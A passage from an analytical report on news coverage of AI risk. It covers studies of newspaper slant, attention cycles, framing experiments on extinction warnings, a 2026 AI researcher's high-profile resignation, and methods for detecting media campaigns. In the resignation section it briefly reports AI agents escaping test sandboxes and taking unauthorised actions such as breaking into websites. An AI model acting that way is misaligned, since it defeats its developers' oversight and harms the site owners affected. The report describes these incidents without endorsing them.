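1. Measure slant. They identified 1,000 phrases that distinguished Republicans from Democrats in Congress in 2005, and counted them in the news pages of 433 newspapers. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.
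2. Measure demand. Within the same local market, right-leaning newspapers sold relatively more copies in Republican neighbourhoods, and left-leaning newspapers sold more in Democratic ones.
3. Estimate the most profitable slant. On a scale where higher numbers mean more Republican language, this was 0.460 for the average newspaper. The actual figure was 0.473.
4. Compare newspapers that share an owner but serve different readers. If owners set the slant, these newspapers should resemble one another even after the researchers allow for local politics.

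In simplified form, their model for newspapers within a state is

slant = λR + u + e

where R is the Republican share of the local vote, λ is how strongly slant follows it, u is the owner's influence and e is everything else. The share of the variation due to readers is then

λ² × Var(R) / Var(slant)

This came to 22%. The owners' share was 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. Newspapers with the same owner resembled one another, with a correlation of 0.29. This fell to 0.09 once Gentzkow and Shapiro accounted for local voting and the state, because owners had mostly bought newspapers in politically similar places.

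Readers might have taken their politics from the newspaper. To account for this possibility, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which a newspaper is unlikely to change. They still found a relationship between readers' politics and newspapers' slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked at stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus, whose reporters usually live far from the readers. The slant of those stories also matched the politics of readers back home, so hiring like-minded local reporters is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

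This is good evidence that newspapers cater to their readers' politics, but it applies to AI only indirectly. About three-quarters of the variation in slant was unexplained. The sample excluded *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and two other newspapers without a clear local market, as well as Associated Press stories, and those are among the main sources of AI news.

Owners may also matter more for AI than for politics in general. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that owners can still influence coverage of subjects in which they have a strong interest. They cite Gilens and Hertzman, who found that newspapers covered the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. An owner with a large investment in AI could affect stories about AI regulation without changing the newspaper's overall slant. Readers care less about most regulations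 than about which party a newspaper favours, so they would be less likely to notice or object.

### Rising and falling attention

Preferences that stay the same cannot explain why a subject suddenly fills the news and then fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed that American public attention to domestic problems passes through five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
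2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that it can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much money and sacrifice a solution would require.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. Another problem usually takes over.
5. The problem attracts occasional bursts of attention, and institutions created during the second stage keep working on it.

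Downs thought that attention often rises and falls without much change in the problem. He believed, for instance, that concern about the environment had grown much faster than the environment had deteriorated. This part of the theory fits AI less well, because the technology changes quickly. A new model with a new ability can restart the cycle before people lose interest.

According to Downs, problems that go through the cycle tend to have three characteristics. They hurt a minority much more than the majority, they result from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Biased hiring software has all three. Existential risk has the second, since AI companies and their customers benefit from the technology, but the risk is to everyone and has so far hurt nobody. Attention to it therefore cannot depend on continued complaints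 from people who suffer from it every day.

The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reproduces much of Downs's article, observes that most concerns come and go in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem, but the economy remains. If that pattern continues, AI should hold public attention longer as a threat to jobs than as a threat to human survival.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory on 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations from 1933 to 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for this activity, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. This supports Downs's claim that a problem does not return to its old obscurity. The finding may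 not apply to news coverage, because government organisations have staff and budgets that help them survive, while a newspaper can quickly drop a subject.

There is less evidence on how interested people are in AI news. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought so in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports a Pew Research Center finding that 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. These polls measure concern. A worried person might read every story about AI or, as Downs suggested, avoid thinking about it, so editors cannot tell from the polls whether people want more coverage.

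### One finding in four frames

Editors also decide what a story is about. A reporter could have put Anthropic's finding about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in any of these frames:

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI is gaining abilities that people may be unable to control | Companies are moving faster than safety research | Slow or stop development |
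| Race with China | A rival government may soon have the same ability | Rules and delays hold American companies back | Build faster and guard the technology |
| Company misconduct | A private company built a dangerous tool and decides who may use it | Weak oversight and the pursuit of profit | Investigate the company and make it liable |
| Present harm | Criminals could attack hospitals and banks that run faulty software | Organisations have neglected repairs | Pay for repairs and protect likely victims |

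All four stories could be accurate, but the remedies for extinction and for a race with China are nearly opposite. The frame also influences the rest of the reporting. A reporter writing about misconduct will call lawyers and former employees, while one writing about present harm will call a hospital. If the hospital has already repaired its software, the present-harm story is much weaker, but the extinction story is unaffected. The industry-funded campaign that paid influencers to talk about China was trying to establish one of these frames, and it could do so without disputing any finding.

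Extinction stories tend to focus on the machine. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes a warning by Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the people who build and use them. Framing the risk as misconduct avoids that mistake, but it can suggest that better-behaved executives would remove the danger, which would be false if careful companies could also lose control of their systems.

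Readers do not necessarily adopt an article's frame. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave students at an American university one of four versions of an article about AI. One presented AI as social progress, one as a Pandora's box, one as both and one as neither. The version with both frames produced stronger positive emotions, but Obozintsev found no other clear effect on the students' feelings or opinions. In written answers, students mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films, so years of science fiction may have influenced them more than a single article could. The experiment is old, and students at one university may react differently from other newspaper readers.

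### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The best-known claim about framing is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The same article argues that wealthy people in the global North can minimise future suffering while remaining ignorant of present suffering.

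Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make individual readers less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis to suit the results.

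The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines on a single topic, either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that writing style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be if they happened.

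The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The P-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
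| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If warnings of extinction distracted readers from immediate harm, their ratings of that harm should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, by 0.42 points in the second experiment. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Frightening news about AI may make people warier of the technology in general.

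Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential warnings raise concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry in every group. This is the strongest available evidence against the claim that such warnings stop readers from caring about bias or lost jobs.

However, the experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once. They cannot show the effect of reading about extinction every day for a month, or whether the rise in concern lasts until the following week. Participants also did not have to choose what to read, as people do online, where someone who clicks on a story about extinction may have less time for one about face recognition. The headlines did not cover a race with China or company misconduct, so the experiments do not show whether those frames distract people from other issues.

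People could also report being more worried about everything at once in the ratings, but a front page has limited space and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction among individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

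Existing counts do not suggest that existential risk distracted newspapers much from other AI issues before the autumn of 2026. It appeared in under 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024, too few to have pushed out many others. The claim that it distracted governments is more plausible. By the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, politicians had discussed existential risk in the White House and Downing Street. But these discussions do not prove that officials neglected discrimination or fraud. Showing that would take evidence that staff, money or legislative time moved from those problems to existential risk.

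Longer exposure might affect people differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses surveys of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, taken before and after Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. It examines changes in the risk they perceived and the priority they gave it. Hearing a talk is closer than reading five headlines to the experience of someone who follows the subject, but people who attend one like this are already unusually interested.

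### Why the press ignores or mocks AI risk

A preference for bad news would lead to more stories about catastrophe, in more alarming language. It does not explain why newspapers seldom mentioned extinction for years, or why some of them mocked people who feared it. Extinction is about the worst news possible, so an editor who cared only about negativity would have put it on the front page much earlier.

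The danger of extinction may seem too remote to hold people's attention. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, people rated existential harms as clearly less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact if they happened. People who thought this way would have little reason to read about extinction, and editors who agreed would have little reason to cover it. But the question about likelihood covered only ten years, so it could not distinguish people who think extinction is impossible from people who expect it in 30 years, even though the two groups might want quite different coverage.

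People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe no higher than that of present harms, which is odd. Perhaps extinction is too abstract to rate on a ten-point scale, or perhaps they gave high scores to anything bad. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says, by contrast, that thought experiments about superintelligence make vivid stories, so the subject is very easy to talk about even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere.

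AI risk can seem both abstract and like science fiction. Readers can easily picture a killer robot from a film, but the results of a safety test are transcripts and percentages. This abstraction helps to explain why editors ignore technical reports, and the films help to explain why warnings are mocked. When a reporter illustrates a warning with a picture from *The Terminator*, readers understand it more easily but are less likely to take it seriously.

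Audiences could also tire of repetition. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's headlines became less likely to attract clicks as the site aged. A headline published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of being clicked, whereas a one standard deviation increase in negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. They suggest that readers got used to Upworthy's style. Other developments over the two years studied may have contributed, including changes Facebook made to its algorithms in response to Upworthy.

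The September 2026 warning from AI insiders reached far more people than the earlier ones Lichtenberg counted, so repetition alone doesn't decide how much attention a warning gets. Audiences probably lose interest in a warning that stays the same, but a new event or a better-known messenger can renew their interest.

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows argued in 1995 that reporters discover a danger and exaggerate it until everyone is frightened. They then look for doubters, write about disarray among the believers and drop the subject until they can discover it again. She had seen this happen twice with the environment. The pattern makes commercial sense because once every outlet has published the warning, an article disputing it offers something new.

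But ridicule of AI risk arrived too quickly for readers' boredom to be the main cause. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By the British summit that November, *The Washington Post* had already published an article that called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

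Gentzkow and Shapiro's work suggests another explanation, that readers like news that agrees with them. Someone who already distrusts Silicon Valley may enjoy an article that mocks its predictions about AI, while someone who already fears AI will prefer a warning. This would explain how alarmed and mocking articles can both find readers in the same week. It would also mean that outlets with different readers should cover AI differently, whereas a universal taste for bad news would push them all in the same direction.

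If outlets match their coverage to readers' tastes, readers' views on extinction risk from AI probably don't divide along party lines. Such a divide would produce a wide gap in coverage, but up to October 2024 right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk only modestly more often than left-leaning ones. Attitudes to technology companies might separate readers better, but they can't be measured from election results, which Gentzkow and Shapiro used to measure local politics.

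## Why did one resignation in September 2026 become world news?

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown to the public when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. According to Gizmodo, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic only months before he left. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

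Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. They had given similar warnings for years, and other employees had already resigned over them. The content of his warning therefore cannot by itself explain the size of the reaction, which makes the case a useful test of what else shapes coverage.

### The sequence of events

Each X post has an ID number that encodes when it was posted, so the posts below can be dated to the minute. Times are US Pacific.

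- 8 September: OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof. On the same day, one of America's most popular podcasts, hosted by Joe Rogan, released an episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop.
- 8 September, 5.04 pm: Coxon began his thread. He had already given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive.
- 8 September, 6.27 pm: Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%.
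- 9 September, 12.33 am: Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the exchange for The Next Web, including Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet.
- 9 September, 8.14 am: Senator Bernie Sanders took up the subject on X.
- Later on 9 September: Coxon spoke to Axios, and somebody created a Wikipedia article about him. The Associated Press, a news agency whose reports other outlets republish, supplied MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).
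- 10 September: Another Associated Press report, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the audience for the posts at 100 million people.
- 13 September: The thread had reached 169 million views, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and had published a plan to keep building.
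- 24 September: Pirate Wires, a technology publication, alleged that a public relations firm had been booking Coxon's interviews.

View counts do not measure news coverage. X adds a view each time it displays a post, even to someone who scrolls past or has seen it before, so 100 million views means fewer than 100 million people. Nobody appears to have published a count of the articles, broadcasts or internet searches that followed. Even a good count of articles would exaggerate how many reporters worked on the story, because many outlets can carry the same agency report. The story clearly received international coverage, since India's Free Press Journal ran a profile, *Meet Jacob Coxon*, that credited the resignation with reviving the debate over existential risk.

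### How much did anyone arrange in advance?

The *Wall Street Journal* exclusive is the best-established piece of advance planning. An exclusive is an information subsidy that also gives the newspaper a story its rivals lack, and so a reason to display it prominently. The Journal's story also gave the little-known Coxon credibility. Reporters elsewhere could cite a national newspaper instead of first establishing who he was, which probably helped the story spread overnight.

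The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the planning went somewhat further. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, he suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plan in group chats, perhaps on the morning of the resignation, and asked them to spread the posts, a request that may also have reached prominent politicians. Lambert presents this as a guess, calls such requests normal practice, and concludes that the episode was "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign.

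The timing of Sanders's post fits the guess only loosely. He posted 15 hours after Coxon, when the story had been spreading all night. The delay does not prove much, because Coxon began his thread after eight in the evening Washington time, but an ally waiting for a signal could have posted sooner. Lambert thinks other politicians simply joined in once the issue was gaining attention, and the same could be true of Sanders.

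Kokotajlo's podcast appearance looks more suspicious, and Lambert admits that the combination resembles a well-executed media campaign. But the Navier-Stokes announcement came on the same day and also fed the alarm. OpenAI had no obvious reason to help a former employee who was about to accuse it of recklessness, so at least one of that day's convenient events was almost certainly a coincidence. The podcast may have been another. Coxon could also have picked the date because he knew the episode was coming, which would have taken no organisation.

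The most serious allegation came 16 days after the resignation, in a Pirate Wires post on X that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the conservative forum Free Republic under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Pirate Wires wrote that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisation, but that unnamed sources said DEY, a public relations firm whose clients include many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source, said to have direct knowledge, added that DEY had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

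The claim about Soares matters more than the claim about Coxon's interviews. Anyone who becomes famous overnight needs help handling interview requests. If DEY started work on 9 September, it could have influenced which programmes Coxon appeared on, but it could not have caused the initial demand for him. Pirate Wires did not say in its post when the firm started. If DEY booked Soares in advance, however, it knew when Coxon would go public and planned to take advantage. That would go beyond what Lambert suspected, but the claim depends on one anonymous person.

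Whether Coxon told the truth also depends on the dates. He could honestly have denied having outside help and then accepted some later. If DEY was already working for him when he denied it, he misled people, and Pirate Wires would be right that the public has an interest in knowing who is behind a warning that influences regulation. The same interest applies to Pirate Wires, whose founder, Mike Solana, has also worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

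Within a day, the conservative site RedState had stated the allegation with more certainty. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, presented it as something that new reporting "reveals". "Receipts" is slang for documentary proof, but Pirate Wires had cited unnamed sources. Galtung and Ruge's idea of replication, in which each link in the news chain sharpens the story, applies to accusations against the media's sources as well as to warnings about AI.

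Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues for coordination from Coxon's past. Goertzel is an AI researcher who opposes the effective altruists' pessimism about AI. On this account, Coxon was not a programmer whose work gradually alarmed him. He already feared advanced AI when he entered the industry, and he chose his moment to speak with the support of a movement that is practised at handling the press. Goertzel's evidence is as follows:

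- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel took the figure from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings and concedes that it is "online gossip" for now, because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.
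- For years 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, had advised talented young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within.

This is fair evidence that Coxon worried about AI before he helped to build it, and that some of the coverage gave readers the wrong impression. Fortune's headline said he quit in alarm "at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". He spent those three years at two companies, and reports of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. If Goertzel is right, Coxon was also alarmed before he saw most of what he saw there.

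It is much weaker evidence of a plan. A scholarship in 2022 does not show that anyone directed a resignation in 2026, and 80,000 Hours offered its advice to anyone. A campaign by people Moskovitz funded would also have attacked Anthropic, in which he had invested. Goertzel also cites Coxon's wish to do work like Kokotajlo's as a sign of an agenda, but Coxon openly told *Time* about that wish. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

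Lambert rejects the idea of a mass campaign mainly on the grounds that nobody, including Coxon, knew the posts would spread so far. This doesn't rule out a plan, since plans can succeed beyond anyone's hopes, but it limits how much a plan could explain. Even if everything Pirate Wires alleged is true, DEY arranged some interviews for two people. Public relations firms do this routinely, and hardly any of their clients become world news.

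The editorial that Welborn reposted inferred a campaign from the suddenness of the panic. But it also mentions the 2023 warning about extinction from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety was behind that warning, which carried far more famous names than Coxon's. If organisation were enough to cause a panic, the panic should have come in 2023.

### Why this warning and not another?

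Coxon told Wired that the reaction was "basically a question of timing". He pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them. Writing on Techdirt the day after the resignation, Moody (2026) counted three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. The latest had come to light only a few days earlier, although OpenAI seems to have known about it for months. Moody dislikes the common description of these agents as "rogue" because it attracts clicks but hides what happened. Still, people had been using the word for months when Coxon posted.

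Lambert likewise compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In this comparison, the summer's incidents and the Navier-Stokes result dried the ground, and Coxon dropped the next match without realising. Unlike most of the others, this explanation accounts for the date. A reader who could dismiss loss of control as science fiction in 2024 had probably seen a news report by September 2026 about an AI system that got out of a test.

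The explanation is also easy to construct after the fact. If nobody had noticed Coxon's posts, commentators could have said that the public was tired of AI after an eventful summer. Other people gave similar warnings at the same time, with much less effect. Gizmodo points out that the journalist Robert Wright had just published a book on the subject with a similar tone. Kokotajlo, who is better known than Coxon was and has warned about the same dangers for years, reached Rogan's enormous audience on the same day. The recent incidents should have helped both of them as much as they helped Coxon.

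Unlike them, Coxon took action by resigning. A resignation is an event, so it fits editors' news values much better than a book or an interview that adds to a continuing argument. Coxon had also given up shares that would have vested about two months later.

Companies usually defend their record when a former employee attacks them, but 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Reporters who could not judge Coxon's forecast could now report that a senior researcher at the company he had just left agreed with it. Other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", according to paddo, and Amodei later partly agreed. If Anthropic had denied the claims, reporters might have had only an ordinary dispute between a company and a former employee.

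Hubinger also gave a number, "more than 10%", which is one researcher's personal judgement but fits in a headline and looks like a measurement. Lambert credits Hubinger with at least being clear that the number referred to killing all humans, because people who discuss existential risk often mean different things by it.

Lambert attributes much of the remaining attention to fear, which he calls "the simplest story" and one people cannot look away from. Fear alone cannot explain why this warning succeeded, since earlier ones were just as frightening, but it may better explain which part of Coxon's message people remembered. Gizmodo describes his main point as a subtler one, that competition between companies could produce AI that nobody can control. The prediction that everyone might die by 2030 was easier to repeat. Lambert regrets the focus on complete extinction, which he considers too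 unlikely to be worth discussing. He thinks people should debate whether AI could help someone attack vital infrastructure or cause a biological disaster.

Critics such as Bode complain that reporters were also too credulous. Whether they were depends on which of two claims they repeated. One claim, that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, is about opinion, and a reporter could check it. Coxon told *Time* that anyone could look at the public statements of the companies' chief executives, and Hubinger had confirmed the claim for at least part of Anthropic. Even this claim was rather broad. Lambert believes that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies holds views like Coxon's, but is not sure they are a majority.

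No reporter could verify the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, because it is a forecast. Readers may take the sincerity of the people making it as evidence that it is true. Lambert gives two reasons to be careful about that step. The first is that staff at the leading companies, particularly Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that can distort their view of technical progress. The second is that many of them expect AI to take over AI research and improve itself ever faster until people lose control, while Lambert expects useful but much smaller gains. People and organisations will still slow the process down, Lambert argues, and systems that are superhuman at mathematics have serious weaknesses elsewhere. Lambert also grants that these researchers have repeatedly been right about AI's abilities. Readers would have learned more about the danger from an article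 setting out this disagreement than from another profile of Coxon.

Some outlets were sceptical. On 10 September, two weeks before Pirate Wires made its allegation, the conservative site Legal Insurrection noted in the headline of *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Gizmodo expressed astonishment at the response to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". These articles challenged the warning but also added to the coverage of it. Outlets that did not believe in the danger could keep writing about Coxon by asking who was behind him, as RedState was still doing 17 days after he resigned.

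Credulity therefore explains some of the errors in the coverage, such as the headline about three years at the lab and the claim that 100 million "people" saw the posts. It is less able to explain why there was so much coverage, since reporters were presumably no better at checking forecasts in 2024, when similar warnings from insiders drew less attention.

### What earlier resignations can show

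Two departures from OpenAI in 2024 offer the closest comparisons:

| | Jan Leike, 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Jacob Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | Researched AI governance at OpenAI | Trained models at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Main complaint | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | OpenAI could not be relied on to act responsibly | Both companies were gambling with people's lives |
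| Publicity | Thread on X | Open letter and *New York Times* interview | *Wall Street Journal* exclusive and thread on X |
| Response from the company | Its chief executive agreed there was more to do | It defended its safety record | Senior staff largely agreed |

Kokotajlo's case is more informative, because he had most of the advantages that people now cite to explain Coxon's success. He was ready to give up valuable shares rather than sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter demanding the right to warn the public, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. This number was far more alarming than Hubinger's,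 though Kokotajlo's definition was broader. The letter made news, but the reaction was much smaller than in September 2026.

An alarming message, a personal sacrifice, organised allies and a major newspaper were therefore not enough to make Kokotajlo's resignation world news in 2024. Unless Coxon's helpers were much more effective than Kokotajlo's, they can't be the main reason for the difference in coverage. They may still have been necessary, because without the exclusive, Coxon's thread might have gone unread, however receptive the public was.

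paddo reports that Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which puts Leike's at about 6 million. That ratio doesn't measure news coverage, because views depend on how X's software distributes posts, which may have changed in two years. Coxon also accused both of the companies he had worked for, whereas Leike's message was milder and he joined Anthropic the same month, so reporters could treat his departure as a move between rivals.

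Neither comparison can show which difference mattered most, because so much changed between 2024 and 2026. AI became far more capable, agents escaped from tests, and Americans turned against data centres. The Anthropic researchers' agreement with Coxon was also new. With only one very large reaction and two smaller ones to compare, any of these changes could have been decisive, or several might have been needed together.

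The summer's incidents would look less important if Coxon were compared with Geoffrey Hinton instead of Leike. Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, made headlines around the world when he left Google in May 2023 and warned about the dangers of AI, long before the incidents of 2026. He was already famous in the field, and Galtung and Ruge would expect his standing to make up for the lack of a recent incident. Coxon had no such standing, so coverage of his resignation depended more on events.

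Chance may also explain part of the difference. Several people have left AI companies with public warnings, and writers are examining Coxon's week because his warning was the one that spread. If each such warning has a small chance of spreading, one eventually will, and whatever was unusual about the person who gave it will then look like the cause.

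## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Arguments about AI coverage most often go wrong by treating proof that a campaign exists as proof that it changed the news, when campaigns often fail. In *No, issuing a press release is not a good way to get media coverage*, Binderkrantz, Jensen and colleagues traced all 356 press releases that five major Danish interest groups issued in one year. They searched five newspapers for related stories and found that more than 300 of the releases were never explicitly mentioned. Someone who read these groups' internal files would see a busy, professional press operation and might assume that it influenced the news, even though newspapers ignored most of its releases.

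The groups may still have had influence in other ways. Binderkrantz and colleagues suggest that direct contact with reporters may work better than press releases, but also that reporters may be the ones who start most of that contact. If so, a group could be in the news every week without its press office having caused any of the coverage.

Binderkrantz, Halpin and Pedersen point out that well-resourced groups could dominate the news because journalists favour them or because they are more active, and that total coverage cannot show which. They therefore compared the groups that lobbied on particular policies with the groups that appeared in news about those policies. Researchers could do the same for an AI bill, using the public record of who lobbied on it. If companies were much more prominent among those quoted than among those who lobbied, reporters' choices would probably explain part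 of the gap.

### Why timing alone misleads

Coverage can change soon after a campaign begins even if the campaign had no effect, yet people often treat the timing as evidence that it worked. Campaigners watch the news when deciding when to begin. An advocacy group has its best chance of placing a story when an AI incident has already caught editors' interest, so coverage would probably have kept rising without the group. A company under attack starts its campaign when coverage is at its worst, and hostile coverage tends to fade anyway as reporters move on.

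The same problem affects the Coxon case, because any publicist involved was working in a week when AI was already in the news.

Timing is better evidence when a campaign starts or stops for reasons unrelated to the news. A reporter's fellowship may end because its nine-month contract is over, whatever AI companies are doing at the time. But a super PAC stops spending after an election, when political reporters also turn to other subjects, so a fall in coverage then would reveal little about the effect of the money.

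### What each explanation predicts

An observation can favour one explanation over another only if the two predict different things. In each row of the table, entries with the same letter make predictions that are the same or too similar for that row's evidence to separate.

| Evidence | Organised campaigns | Reporters who cannot check claims | Audience demand | News values and familiar frames | Events |
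|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Coverage rises after pitches or payments, even in quiet weeks | No particular pattern | Coverage rises after similar stories attract readers | Coverage jumps at dramatic moments (A) | Coverage jumps when AI does something new (A) |
| Wording | Articles repeat the campaign's phrases (B) | Articles repeat the phrases of whoever supplied the material (B) | Headlines come to resemble those that won clicks | Stories from different sources share the same few plots | Articles follow incident reports and test results |
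| Differences between outlets | Coverage changes most where the campaign made contact or paid | Outlets without specialists make more mistakes | Coverage follows readers' tastes and the outlet's need for clicks | Small, because editors share the same habits (C) | Small, because the same things happen for everyone (C) |
| Errors | They favour the campaign's side (D) | They match the errors in the source material | They favour what readers like to hear (D) | They add drama and leave out conditions | Few, with no consistent slant |
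| After funding stops | Coverage returns towards its old level | No change (E) | No change (E) | No change (E) | No change (E) |

More specific questions can separate some explanations that otherwise make the same predictions. Whether events or news values drive coverage, it should jump when an AI agent escapes from a test. A large but undramatic improvement in what models can do is a better test. Reporters should write about it when it happens if events drive coverage, but wait for a more dramatic development, such as a resignation over it, if news values matter more.

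News stories that repeat a campaign's wording could be the result of either a successful campaign or a newsroom that copies everybody. Researchers should therefore look at how the same reporters treated material from the campaign's opponents. If the reporters repeated both sides' claims equally readily, the main problem is poor fact-checking.

Errors that favour one side could come from a campaign or from outlets catering to their readers. Researchers could distinguish the two by studying outlets whose readers dislike the campaign's message, because catering to those readers would produce errors in the opposite direction. Owners who invest in AI complicate this test, so researchers would also need to compare outlets that share an owner but serve different readers, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did.

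Only the campaign explanation implies that coverage will fall back when the funding ends, so a fall is unusually informative. Continued coverage is less informative, because a campaign may have trained reporters who still cover AI, or popularised a frame that others now use without being paid. Anyone testing the campaign explanation should say beforehand how large a fall they expect and how soon, because the test cannot refute the explanation if both a fall and continued coverage count as support for it.

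### Matching campaign text to published text

Researchers can trace a campaign's influence by looking for its words in the news, as Wetts did with press releases about climate change. They need the campaign's material, with the date and time of each item, and everything the chosen outlets published afterwards. They also need the same kind of material from the campaign's opponents and from groups with no stake in the dispute.

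Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer (2017), in *Partisan Bias in Message Selection*, show how the work proceeds. They studied the last six weeks of Austria's 2013 election campaign:

1. They collected 1,496 press releases from six parties and 6,512 reports from eight daily newspapers.
2. They paired each release with the reports that appeared the next day, which produced about 270,000 pairs.
3. Software designed to catch cheating students picked out 1,785 pairs with overlapping text. The researchers set it to flag even slight resemblances, so that it would miss few real matches.
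4. A person read each of these pairs. A release counted as successful if the report covered the same topic and presented the release's author as a speaker.

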